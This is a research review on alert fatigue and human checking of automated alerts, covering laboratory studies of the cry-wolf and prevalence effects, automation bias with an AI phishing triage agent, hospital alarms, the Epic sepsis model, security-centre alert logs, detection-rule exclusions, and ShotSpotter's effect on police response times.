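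People's trust in an alarm's silence can also be fragile. When the share of good containers among those that raised no alarm fell from 98% to 93%, Manzey's students who could check went from checking none of these containers to checking about 40%. With the third task added, they checked only about 9% after the same fall. So people under pressure were more likely both to ignore poor alerts and to assume that silence was safe.

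### Why people miss rare targets

Even an investigator who opens every alert may fail to recognise a real case. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that resembled baggage screening, people looked at grey pictures of semi-transparent, overlapping objects and decided whether each contained a tool (described in Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

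Researchers already knew that people watching for a rare, brief signal often miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that screening is different because the image stays in view until the searcher moves on. People still miss rare targets, even when they can look for as long as they like.

The main explanation is a shift in the decision criterion, meaning the amount of evidence people require before they say "yes". Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, assumes that each item gives the observer an impression of some strength. In an invented example, the strength averages 0 for harmless items and 2 for real cases, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Someone who says "yes" to anything above 1 misses 16% of real cases and wrongly flags 16% of harmless items. If they raise the criterion to 1.5, they miss 31% and wrongly flag 7%, even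 though their ability to tell the two kinds apart has not changed.

A higher criterion reduces the total number of mistakes when real cases are rare. If p is the share of items that are real cases, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes in this example is

criterion = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

When half the alerts are real cases, this gives a criterion of 1. At the payment company, where about 1.9% of alerts are right, it gives almost 3, and an investigator who used that criterion would miss 84% of the frauds in the alerts they checked. To keep the criterion at 1, they would have to treat a missed fraud as about 53 times as bad as a wrongly confirmed payment. Managers who judge investigators by the share of decisions they get right could therefore push them towards missing fraud.

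People may also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. The best-known account of the prevalence effect includes both a higher criterion and a lower quitting threshold, which is how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. Researchers still disagree about the quitting threshold. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects earlier quitting as the explanation for the effect in searches of moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe's group forced people to respond more slowly, they did not find more rare targets. Giving investigators more time for each alert may therefore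 offset the effect less than managers hope.

The evidence for a criterion shift is strong, but the usual size of the shift is uncertain. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the items contained one, a very large difference. People's ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified.

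Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the shift by telling people after every decision whether they were right. The shift was larger with this feedback, which many investigators don't get. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, a task close to checking a facial recognition alert, in which the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets as real targets became rarer. An investigator whose checks usually prove an alert false might therefore shift more than one whose alerts mostly stay unconfirmed.

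### Tests on trained staff

The best test of whether the prevalence effect occurs among professionals at work is a study of radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of X-rays with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 X-rays in a single laboratory session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal screening.

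The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though chance could explain that difference. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so other features of ordinary work could have contributed to the misses. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation was the cause, because radiologists should care more about patients they believe are real than about an experiment.

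Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test by Wolfe's group in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were common only in the fourth set. Screeners found them more reliably in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

The gap was even bigger in an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the banned objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rarest objects, which could explain some of the difference.

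The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. That explanation fits a criterion shift, since a slightly higher criterion makes little difference to an obvious case.

### How the two effects combine

The cry-wolf effect lowers the share of true alerts that investigators check, and the prevalence effect lowers the share of those they recognise as true. The chain formula multiplies these two shares. Suppose the payment company's investigators check 85% of the 95 true alerts each day and recognise 88% of the frauds they see, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. They would then find 71 frauds a day. If their recognition rate fell to the 70% that radiologists achieved in the clinic, they would find 57. If they also checked only 70%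 of the true alerts, they would find 47.

The effects could also reinforce each other. An investigator who wrongly dismisses a fraud remembers it as a false positive, so the software seems less precise than it is. If the investigator recognizes 70% of frauds, a queue in which 1.9% of alerts are correct would appear to have only 1.3% correct. This could make the investigator even more willing to skip or dismiss alerts.

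The existing experiments could not measure this cycle because Manzey's students got the right answer whenever they checked, and Wolfe's searchers had to judge every picture.

### When people trust the software too much

Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept an automated verdict without checking it properly. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested for it among 167 professional security analysts in Microsoft's trial of its own product. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw an AI agent's verdict on each email, with its reasons, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails,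 so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue: an attack labelled safe and a safe email labelled malicious.

Analysts who saw the false "safe" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged the same kind of email without AI. The false "malicious" verdict made no clear difference, as 54% of analysts with AI and 48% without it called the harmless email an attack. In Meyer's terms, the agent produced too much reliance, with no sign of extra compliance.

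Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email is malicious, and that the agent can close emails it rates as safe because analysts mostly agree with those ratings. The first conclusion is plausible but rests on a single planted error per analyst. The second is weaker, because analysts who saw a false "safe" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, and those attacks would be missed if nobody reviewed the emails. Closing such emails automatically could still be worthwhile if it frees enough time for other checks.

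Whether people dismiss or accept too many alerts seems to depend on precision and workload. When Manzey and colleagues added a third task, students whose alerts had 10% precision ignored most of them, while students whose alerts had 70% precision acted on most without checking. In both cases, busy people relied on the software's past accuracy instead of checking. Manzey and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which a higher workload made people follow decision aids that were right 60% to 70% of the time.

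Students checked more at 30% precision than at 70%, even though ignoring an alert at 30% carries the same risk of a mistake as acting on one at 70%, and the experiment penalised both mistakes equally. They were apparently more reluctant to ignore an alert than to go along with it.

By this reasoning, the payment company should worry mainly about investigators dismissing real frauds. London's facial recognition has the opposite problem. Almost all its alerts are right, so an officer may come to trust a match over a person's identity documents. The two tendencies can also reinforce each other. If software labels an alert "probably harmless" in a queue that is nearly all false positives, the label matches what the investigator already expects.

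### From the laboratory to the workplace

Recent experiments on security alerts have not settled how investigators respond to different false-positive rates. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students sort 16 simulated alerts each, but it compared four ways of explaining an alert rather than different false-positive rates. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reports a simulation that assumed analysts would escalate only alerts scored at 0.7 or higher. In the simulation, badly presented confidence scores increased missed attacks, from 23,693 to 32,490 with one of the two detection models. The paper also proposes a study of 40 people but has no results from it, so it is still unknown whether real analysts follow that rule.

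The older experiments have more data, but their participants worked under easier conditions than most investigators. Manzey's student participants worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, after a practice round. Sessions that short can't show whether months of false positives would make people more dismissive or teach them to recognise harmless alerts quickly.

The students also risked little more than part of a bonus of at most €15. Higher stakes might make people more careful, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation helps with rare targets. But the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed they were reading real patients' X-rays. Working alone may matter less than one would expect, at least for the prevalence effect. Wolfe's group found that searching in pairs did not improve people's detection of rare targets.

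*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a field study, found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. It examined 497 alerts about aircraft that might come too close to each other, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert appeared. Controllers follow the aircraft on radar anyway, so they can judge an alert quickly, much like the students in Manzey's second experiment. Their alerts were also far more reliable than the payment company's, nearly all of which are false.

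## Alert records from hospitals and computer security teams

Hospitals and security centres log their alerts, and a few research teams have matched those logs with video, patient records or incident reports. Most of the alerts needed no action, and in several studies staff responded more slowly or less often when they received more alerts. Researchers have much less evidence about harm, because they can rarely count the sick patients or attacks that staff missed while busy with other alerts.

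### Bedside monitors

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a hospital in Philadelphia. Half the children were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the patient, and every door and window through which staff could look in. The monitors raised 5,070 alerts in 210 hours. Research assistants watched the recordings and judged whether each alert showed the child's true condition and whether it needed action, and a physician reviewed their judgments. An alert counted as needing action if it led staff to treat the child or consult a colleague, or if it should have but staff missed or misread it.

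Hospital researchers call all other alerts "nonactionable", meaning nobody needed to do anything. That differs from an unactionable alert, which lacks the information an investigator needs. The Philadelphia nurses received both kinds. Most alerts about a patient's condition also sent the nurse a text message that gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

Of the alerts about children's vital signs and heart rhythms, 12.9% needed action in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. Many of the others were correct but trivial. In intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alerts showed the child's true heart rate, but only 1% needed action, compared with 39% of oxygen alerts. On the ward, 61% of all vital-sign and heart-rhythm alerts were wrong, often because of a poor signal.

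The researchers then looked at potentially critical alerts that sounded while no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window. They compared these times with how many alerts from the same child's equipment had needed no action in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alerts that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
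|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses took longer to respond with each step up in the number of earlier alerts. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, and the median was shortest in the group with the most earlier alerts. The slowest ward responses did get slower, and a quarter of the alerts in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or more. The top groups are small, with 27 alerts in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and chance could explain the differences between them and the middle groups.

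This evidence about behaviour fits the cry-wolf effect, but Bonafide and colleagues counted only alerts from the same child, not all the alerts a nurse had heard that day. A nurse who has already fixed a child's loose sensor five times has good reason to expect the same problem the sixth time. That expectation need not slow the nurse's response to the child next door. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were.

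A larger study at the same hospital dealt with some of these problems. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia says the researchers analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients, using models that could include several influences on response time at once. According to the news service HealthDay, 50 of the 11,745 alerts were critical. Nurses responded to the critical alerts in about a minute on average, but took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of all alerts. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a US government summary, reports that less than 1% of the alerts needed action.

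So the nurses did not treat all alerts alike, and the long waits were mostly for less important ones. They probably knew which children to worry about. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that nurses used clinical details and the surrounding situation to decide how to respond, and that they thought treatment necessary in only 7% of the responses observed. However, fifty critical alerts are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous delay. Nurses in the 2017 study were also slower when they had more than one patient, and a little slower with each hour of the shift. First-year nurses responded faster than their more experienced colleagues, which could mean that experienced nurses pay less attention to alerts or that they judge them better.

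A much larger set of records, from emergency departments, shows a smaller effect for the most severe alerts. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alerts from three Swedish departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as those for a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alerts about patients in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. For every extra 100 alerts an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the most severe alerts and about 21 seconds longer to confirm less severe ones. But staff confirm an alert by acknowledging it on the monitor, which they can do without examining the patient properly. The researchers also could not tell which alerts were true.

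Other hospital records count alerts without showing how staff responded. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alerts in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Such short alerts are often unnecessary, but their length alone doesn't prove it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a research review, includes some evidence of staff responses. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, and in some of them staff ignored alerts or deliberately turned them off.

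### Reminders and drug warnings in clinics

Doctors also get alerts while using patients' electronic records, and their responses are easy to count because they can accept or override each alert with a click. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of family clinics in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

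Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in this share was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance.

A 30% drop in acceptance with each added reminder is large enough to cancel out the extra reminders. Suppose a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 25% of them, or 0.5 per visit. At three reminders the rate would fall to 17.5%, or about 0.53 accepted per visit. At four it would be 12.25%, or 0.49, and at six the clinician would accept only about 0.36 per visit. If more reminders really cause lower acceptance, a clinic that already sends three per visit, close to this study's median of 3.2, would gain nothing by sending a fourth.

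But low acceptance could partly explain the number of reminders and repeats, because a clinician who ignores a reminder about an overdue test may well see it again at the patient's next visit. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert. They followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine. Six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier trial they cite found that responses to messages about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

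Wider evidence on whether the number of alerts affects how people respond is also mixed. An influential review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug warnings, but it found no relationship across studies between the number of warnings and the share overridden. Comparisons across hospitals can hide an effect, since doctors at a hospital with few warnings may still override many of them if they are badly chosen.

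Clinicians are often right to override a warning, for example when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Ancker and colleagues did not judge which overrides were mistakes, so their results measure clinicians' behaviour, not harm to patients. They cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to find drug warnings that clinicians should not have overridden. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of less important warnings that appeared at the same time.

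### The Epic sepsis model

Bedside monitors and drug warnings mostly apply simple rules, but hospitals have also bought prediction models. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that scored hospital patients for their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the best-known test of such a model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

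The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.63. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays. A hospital that followed up every alert would have checked roughly eight stays for each one that involved sepsis. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

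Epic disputed the study, largely over what counted as sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he or she considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Timing matters because an alert that arrives after doctors have started treatment can count as a success under one definition and be useless under another.

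Wong and colleagues measured how well the software worked, not how staff responded or whether patients died because of it. Epic has since redesigned the model, so the 2021 figures describe an older version. They also come from a single threshold. The 2026 simulation by Chan and colleagues suggests that choosing a better threshold can matter more for patients than slightly raising the AUC.

### Labelling 14 million security alerts

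Security centres rarely let outsiders see their alerts. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of software for screening security alerts and found that only a few included tests in a working centre. The records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois are therefore unusually valuable, although they come from one team of nine.

Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts from 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The centre received about 135,000 alerts a day in the first part of this period and about 25,000 in the second. Events elsewhere on the internet caused some of the largest surges. A new variant of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, scanned the centre heavily in early 2018, and scans for a newly discovered flaw in the Log4j software caused another peak in early 2022.

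In the second period, the centre's blocking router still left nearly 14,000 alerts a day for people to handle. If each took ten minutes to check, the centre would have needed about 380 investigators. Its nine staff can't have examined these alerts one by one. The logs count the alerts that reached the team but do not record which ones anybody opened.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. For successful attacks, they took the addresses of the attackers and the affected machines from the centre's incident reports, then looked for alerts with the same addresses on the same day. They found 1,114, or about 0.01% of all alerts. For failed attacks, they used alerts for traffic that the router had blocked, after removing those with a known innocent explanation. Almost all the blocked attempts were scans by outsiders looking for a way in.

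An alert contains nothing that marks it as a benign trigger, meaning a correct match for something the organisation allows. To identify these triggers, the researchers and two of the centre's analysts went through each category and drew up rules and lists of permitted activity. Outside companies that the centre brought in to test its defences accounted for 2.7 million benign triggers. Another 1.4 million came from websites that the centre hosted for partner organisations, which set off alerts because an outside web address pointing to an internal machine can be a sign of a break-in. The researchers also counted 2.6 million logging failures as benign triggers, although these had nothing to do with attacks.

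Even people inside the centre didn't always know what was permitted. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, which made attempts on 573 days, was a scanner that one of the centre's own staff had set up to test the blocking router and had not documented. Some of the 24% of alerts that the researchers could not classify may be attacks that nobody noticed.

The 0.01% figure also rests on very few attacks. All 1,114 real alerts came from three incidents, and 1,101 of them came from the database break-in of November 2021. Without that break-in, the share would have been about one alert in 1.1 million. The figure describes the mix of real and false alerts in this queue, but it is a poor estimate of how likely the next alert is to be real.

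In the full period from 2018, the centre discovered seven of the 11 known attacks through its network monitoring. One of these, a case of cryptocurrency mining, set off a single relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts in total. The monitoring raised no relevant alerts for the other four, so the known attacks are not evidence that staff overlooked real attacks because of the volume of alerts.

In the database break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until 7:11, about three and a half hours later. In the meantime, the intruder was scanning other networks and guessing passwords. In two decades of incident reports, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between eight and ten in the morning. They discovered the most attacks on Mondays and the fewest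 on Sundays. The centre was open around the clock but had fewer people at night and at weekends, so staffing probably explains much of this pattern.

### How exclusions accumulate

Security teams often call an exception to a noisy rule an exclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* tracked exclusions over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy. Each rule change has a dated record, often with the maintainer's reason.

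One rule, for example, raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. Defender removes and restores its own tasks when it upgrades, so each upgrade produced an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which belong to machines. The exclusion stopped the upgrade alerts, but it also stopped alerts about anything else that used such an account.

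To find cases like this, the researchers compared successive versions of each rule. They counted an exclusion as added when a new version expanded the conditions that silence the rule but not the activity it detects. Across 8,234 changes, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with a narrower reach and 37 with a wider one. One researcher checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the additions the method had identified in it, which suggests that about 1,360 of the 1,642 were real. Errors at that rate are too few to explain the gap between additions and withdrawals.

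The researchers estimate that 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and maintainers who did remove one usually did so within the first year. The proposed explanation is that people review a rule when it raises an alert they dislike, whereas an exclusion produces no alerts and so gives nobody a reason to look at it again. Maintainers kept exclusions just as long when the affected rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique, but there were only 71 such exclusions, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

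A long-lived exclusion may still be needed, since removing it while the harmless program still runs would only bring back the false positives. The danger depends on how easily an attacker can imitate what the rule ignores. An attacker with no special privileges could match about 64% of the file locations and names in the exclusions, often just by giving a program the right name. Another 33% specified protected folders, which an attacker could use only after gaining greater control of the machine.

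Some exclusions are also very broad. One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used in making backup copies, because ransomware often tampers with those copies before it encrypts a victim's files. In October 2022 maintainers excluded every program in the standard Program Files folders. In a note, they asked each organisation to replace this exclusion with one for the specific backup programs it used, but the broad version was still in the public rule three and a half years later. Any organisation that copied the rule without making this change would get no alert from it when a program in those folders loaded the component.

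This is evidence that attacks could be missed, but not that any were. The researchers examined the text of public rules and did not observe a working security centre or an attacker. They cite an experiment by Uetz and colleagues, who designed ways around widely used detection rules and found that nearly half could be evaded in a real company's network. The experiment shows that gaps in rules can be exploited, but not how many of those gaps came from exclusions or how often criminals use them. Many organisations also edit the public rules, and their private versions may be better or worse.

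### Busy shifts and unchecked alerts

A link between many alerts and slow responses can appear even if the alerts slow nobody down. Suppose nurses take four minutes to answer an alert on a quiet shift and ten on a busy one, however many alerts came before it. Suppose also that 80% of the alerts that follow few others occur on quiet shifts, while 80% of those that follow many others occur on busy ones. The average response time will be 5.2 minutes for the first group and 8.8 for the second. A researcher who looked only at alert counts could attribute this difference to alert fatigue, when the cause was that nurses had more patients to look after.

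Staffing can also hide a real effect. In the Swedish emergency departments, hours with more alerts tended to have more staff, and Johansson and colleagues did not measure how many alerts each nurse heard. Extra colleagues may have kept responses fast even if each person was becoming less attentive. Very ill patients can hide the effect too, because they set off more alerts but may also keep nurses nearby and watchful.

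Ancker and colleagues found no link between how often clinicians accepted reminders and how many patients or visits they had, but those counts were yearly totals. A clinician with a light year can still have very busy days, and yearly totals would not show whether reminders went unread on those days. A stronger study would compare the same person on similar shifts with different numbers of alerts, or change the number of alerts at random.

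Missed cases are even harder to study, because nobody knows whether an unchecked alert was real. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack that an analyst wrongly dismissed can continue undetected.

Suppose a team receives 5,000 alerts, checks 1,000 of them and finds ten real cases. If real cases are equally common among the unchecked alerts, those contain another 40. If the team checked the most suspicious alerts first, the rest may contain only a handful. The log would be the same in both situations, although the team would have found 20% of the real cases in the first and perhaps most of them in the second.

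The team could check a random sample of the alerts it skipped, but when real cases are rare, the sample has to be large. Suppose the team checks 200 of the remaining 4,000 alerts and finds no real cases. There could still be dozens among the rest. If there were 58 among the 4,000, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. To be reasonably sure that fewer than ten remained, the team, which skipped these alerts for lack of time, would have to check more than a quarter of them.

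In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but the finding comes from incident reports, which leave out the incidents nobody recognised and the many alerts that tired staff handled correctly. The reports therefore can't show how often alarm fatigue leads to serious incidents.

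Bonafide and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using cameras, which let a physician judge an alert even when no nurse had answered it. Reviewing the video took hours for each patient, and too few alerts needed urgent treatment for the researchers to study how nurses' behaviour changed after a real emergency. They suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a child would answer that child's next alert faster.

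## Gunshot detection and police response times

Hospital and security records rarely show what other work suffers while staff check alerts. Chicago offers better evidence because it installed a gunshot detection system called ShotSpotter in only some police districts. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) found that officers in those districts responded more slowly to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire.

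### Two human checks

ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones on streetlights and buildings. Software classifies loud bangs and locates each one from small differences in when the sound reached each microphone. An employee at the company's review centre then examines the recording, the shape of the sound wave and the number of sensors that picked it up to decide whether it was gunfire. The *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024 by the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial watchdog, explains that reviewers should decide in less than 60 seconds and that they dismiss most sounds.

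If the reviewer thinks the sound was gunfire, the police get an alert and send officers to look for victims, witnesses and evidence such as bullet casings. Chicago's officers had to search everything within 25 metres of the reported spot.

People therefore check each sound twice, first a reviewer at the company and then police officers at the scene, and the second check takes far more time. An earlier draft of the Chicago paper, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), reports that an average of 3.35 officers went to each alert and spent about 20 minutes at the scene. That is about 67 minutes of police time per alert, compared with a minute or less for the company's reviewer.

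### What happened to other emergency calls

Chicago introduced ShotSpotter one district at a time between January 2017 and May 2018, starting where gun violence was worst and eventually covering 12 of its 22 police districts. Officers then spent a combined 75 hours or so a day responding to about 70 alerts. The alerts roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed an urgent response. Each alert had the same priority as a 911 emergency call about an immediate threat to life, and dispatchers sent the same officers to both.

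Topper and Ferrazares used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in response times in districts that got ShotSpotter with the change in districts that did not. A before-and-after comparison alone could mislead because response times may have changed across the whole city for other reasons. Comparing only districts with and without ShotSpotter could also mislead because the districts that got it were more violent to begin with. Suppose the average time to send an officer rose from 280 to 360 seconds in districts that got the system, and from 270 to 290 seconds in districts that did not. The estimated effect of the system is the 80-second increase in the first group minus the 20-second increase in the second, or 60 seconds. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. The researchers found no sign that response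 times in the two groups were drifting apart in the year before installation.

The published paper reports that once a district had ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to a 911 call unrelated to gunfire. Officers reached the scene 13% later and were 9% less likely to make an arrest. The draft, which has nearly identical results, used about 3.6 million top-priority 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. In it, dispatchers sent officers 64 seconds later, compared with an average dispatch time of 4.7 minutes, and officers reached the scene 103 seconds later, compared with an average response time of 12.9 minutes.

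Arrests were already rare, at 2.5% of these calls, so a 9% drop means about one fewer arrest per 440 calls. Officers also reported finding nobody at the scene more often and restoring the peace less often, as would be expected if they were arriving too late. Topper and Ferrazares attribute the drop in arrests to calls that did not involve guns. The estimated drop for gun calls was almost as large in percentage points, but there were too few of these calls to distinguish it from chance.

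An average district had about 73 top-priority calls a day, so the 12 districts would have lost about two arrests a day in total. About 2.2% of alerts led to an arrest, or about one and a half arrests a day. These estimates are too rough to show whether total arrests rose or fell, and police would have made some of the alert arrests anyway. The draft also found no clear change in the total number of gun arrests, gun crimes solved or gun victims, even though officers were responding to far more reports of gunfire.

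Some delays may have affected people's health. Police arrived about 69 seconds later at calls for emergency medical help, and Chicago's ambulance crews are supposed to wait for the police if a scene may be dangerous. The researchers did not measure whether the delays harmed any patients.

### Did the alerts cause the delay?

If alerts slow other responses by keeping officers busy, the delay should be longer when fewer officers are working. Topper and Ferrazares tested this by comparing days when a district had more officer-hours than usual with days when it had fewer. With ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 27% longer to send someone on days with fewer officer-hours and 14% longer on days with more.

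On the evening shift, when alerts were common, officers reached 911 calls nearly three minutes later than they would have without the system, while arrival times hardly changed on the day shift, when there were few alerts. In districts that already had ShotSpotter, each additional alert in a day was associated with officers being sent to a 911 call about six seconds later.

These patterns are good evidence that alerts took officers away from other calls, but the size of the delay is harder to explain. A district with the system had about six alerts a day. If each added six seconds, they would account for only a little over half of the 64-second delay. The alerts also took only 75 officer-hours a day, or about six per district, while officers in an average district worked more than 1,300 hours a day. The 75 hours leave out travel, and a little extra work can cause long waits when officers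 are already busy most of the time. Even so, adding less than 1% to the workload would have this effect only if very few of those officers were free to take urgent calls. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that a district would need 36% more officers to cancel out the later arrivals, which is far more officer time than the alerts used.

Something else may therefore have changed in the same districts at about the same time. The most obvious candidate is the technology centres that Chicago opened in its police districts, on average about ten weeks before ShotSpotter arrived. When the researchers allowed for these centres, the estimated delay became slightly longer. Their results also held when they left out 2020, the first year of the pandemic, or any single district. The results were less certain when they dropped the ten districts that never got ShotSpotter and compared only earlier adopters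 with later ones. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

Missing data also weaken the arrival figure. Officers did not record when they arrived at about 45% of the calls, so the 13% estimate comes from the rest. After a district got ShotSpotter, the share of calls with no arrival time rose by about four percentage points. Topper and Ferrazares suspect that officers who are running late are more likely to leave out the arrival time. If so, the missing arrivals were later than average and the true delay was more than 13%.

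The delay in sending an officer was almost the same for calls with and without a recorded arrival, but this comparison was imprecise and could have missed a difference of about a minute. Missing arrival times do not affect the 22% estimate, because the records include a dispatch time for every call.

### New York's unconfirmed alerts

The Chicago study measured the burden of alerts but could not show how many were right. The New York City Comptroller's auditors examined accuracy using 940 alerts from June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and found that 47 (5%) had another cause, such as firecrackers. They found no proof either way for the remaining 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors examined, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

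Officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each alert that proved false and 32 minutes on each unconfirmed one. The total for June was 426.9 hours if one officer went to each alert, and twice that if two did. Unconfirmed alerts may take longer because an officer who finds burnt-out firecrackers can leave, while one who finds nothing has to keep looking. The police told the auditors that they do not call anyone in on overtime for alerts because officers already on patrol respond. But Chicago's experience suggests that those officers might otherwise have been free for another call.

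Real gunfire can go unconfirmed. Someone may fire into the air and drive off, or pick up the casings before the police arrive, and a revolver does not eject its casings. Witnesses may not want to talk. New York's police count a shooting as confirmed if they find physical evidence, video, a victim or a witness, make an arrest at the scene, or receive a 911 call reporting the shooting. They told the auditors that later investigation confirms some alerts, but they do not track how many.

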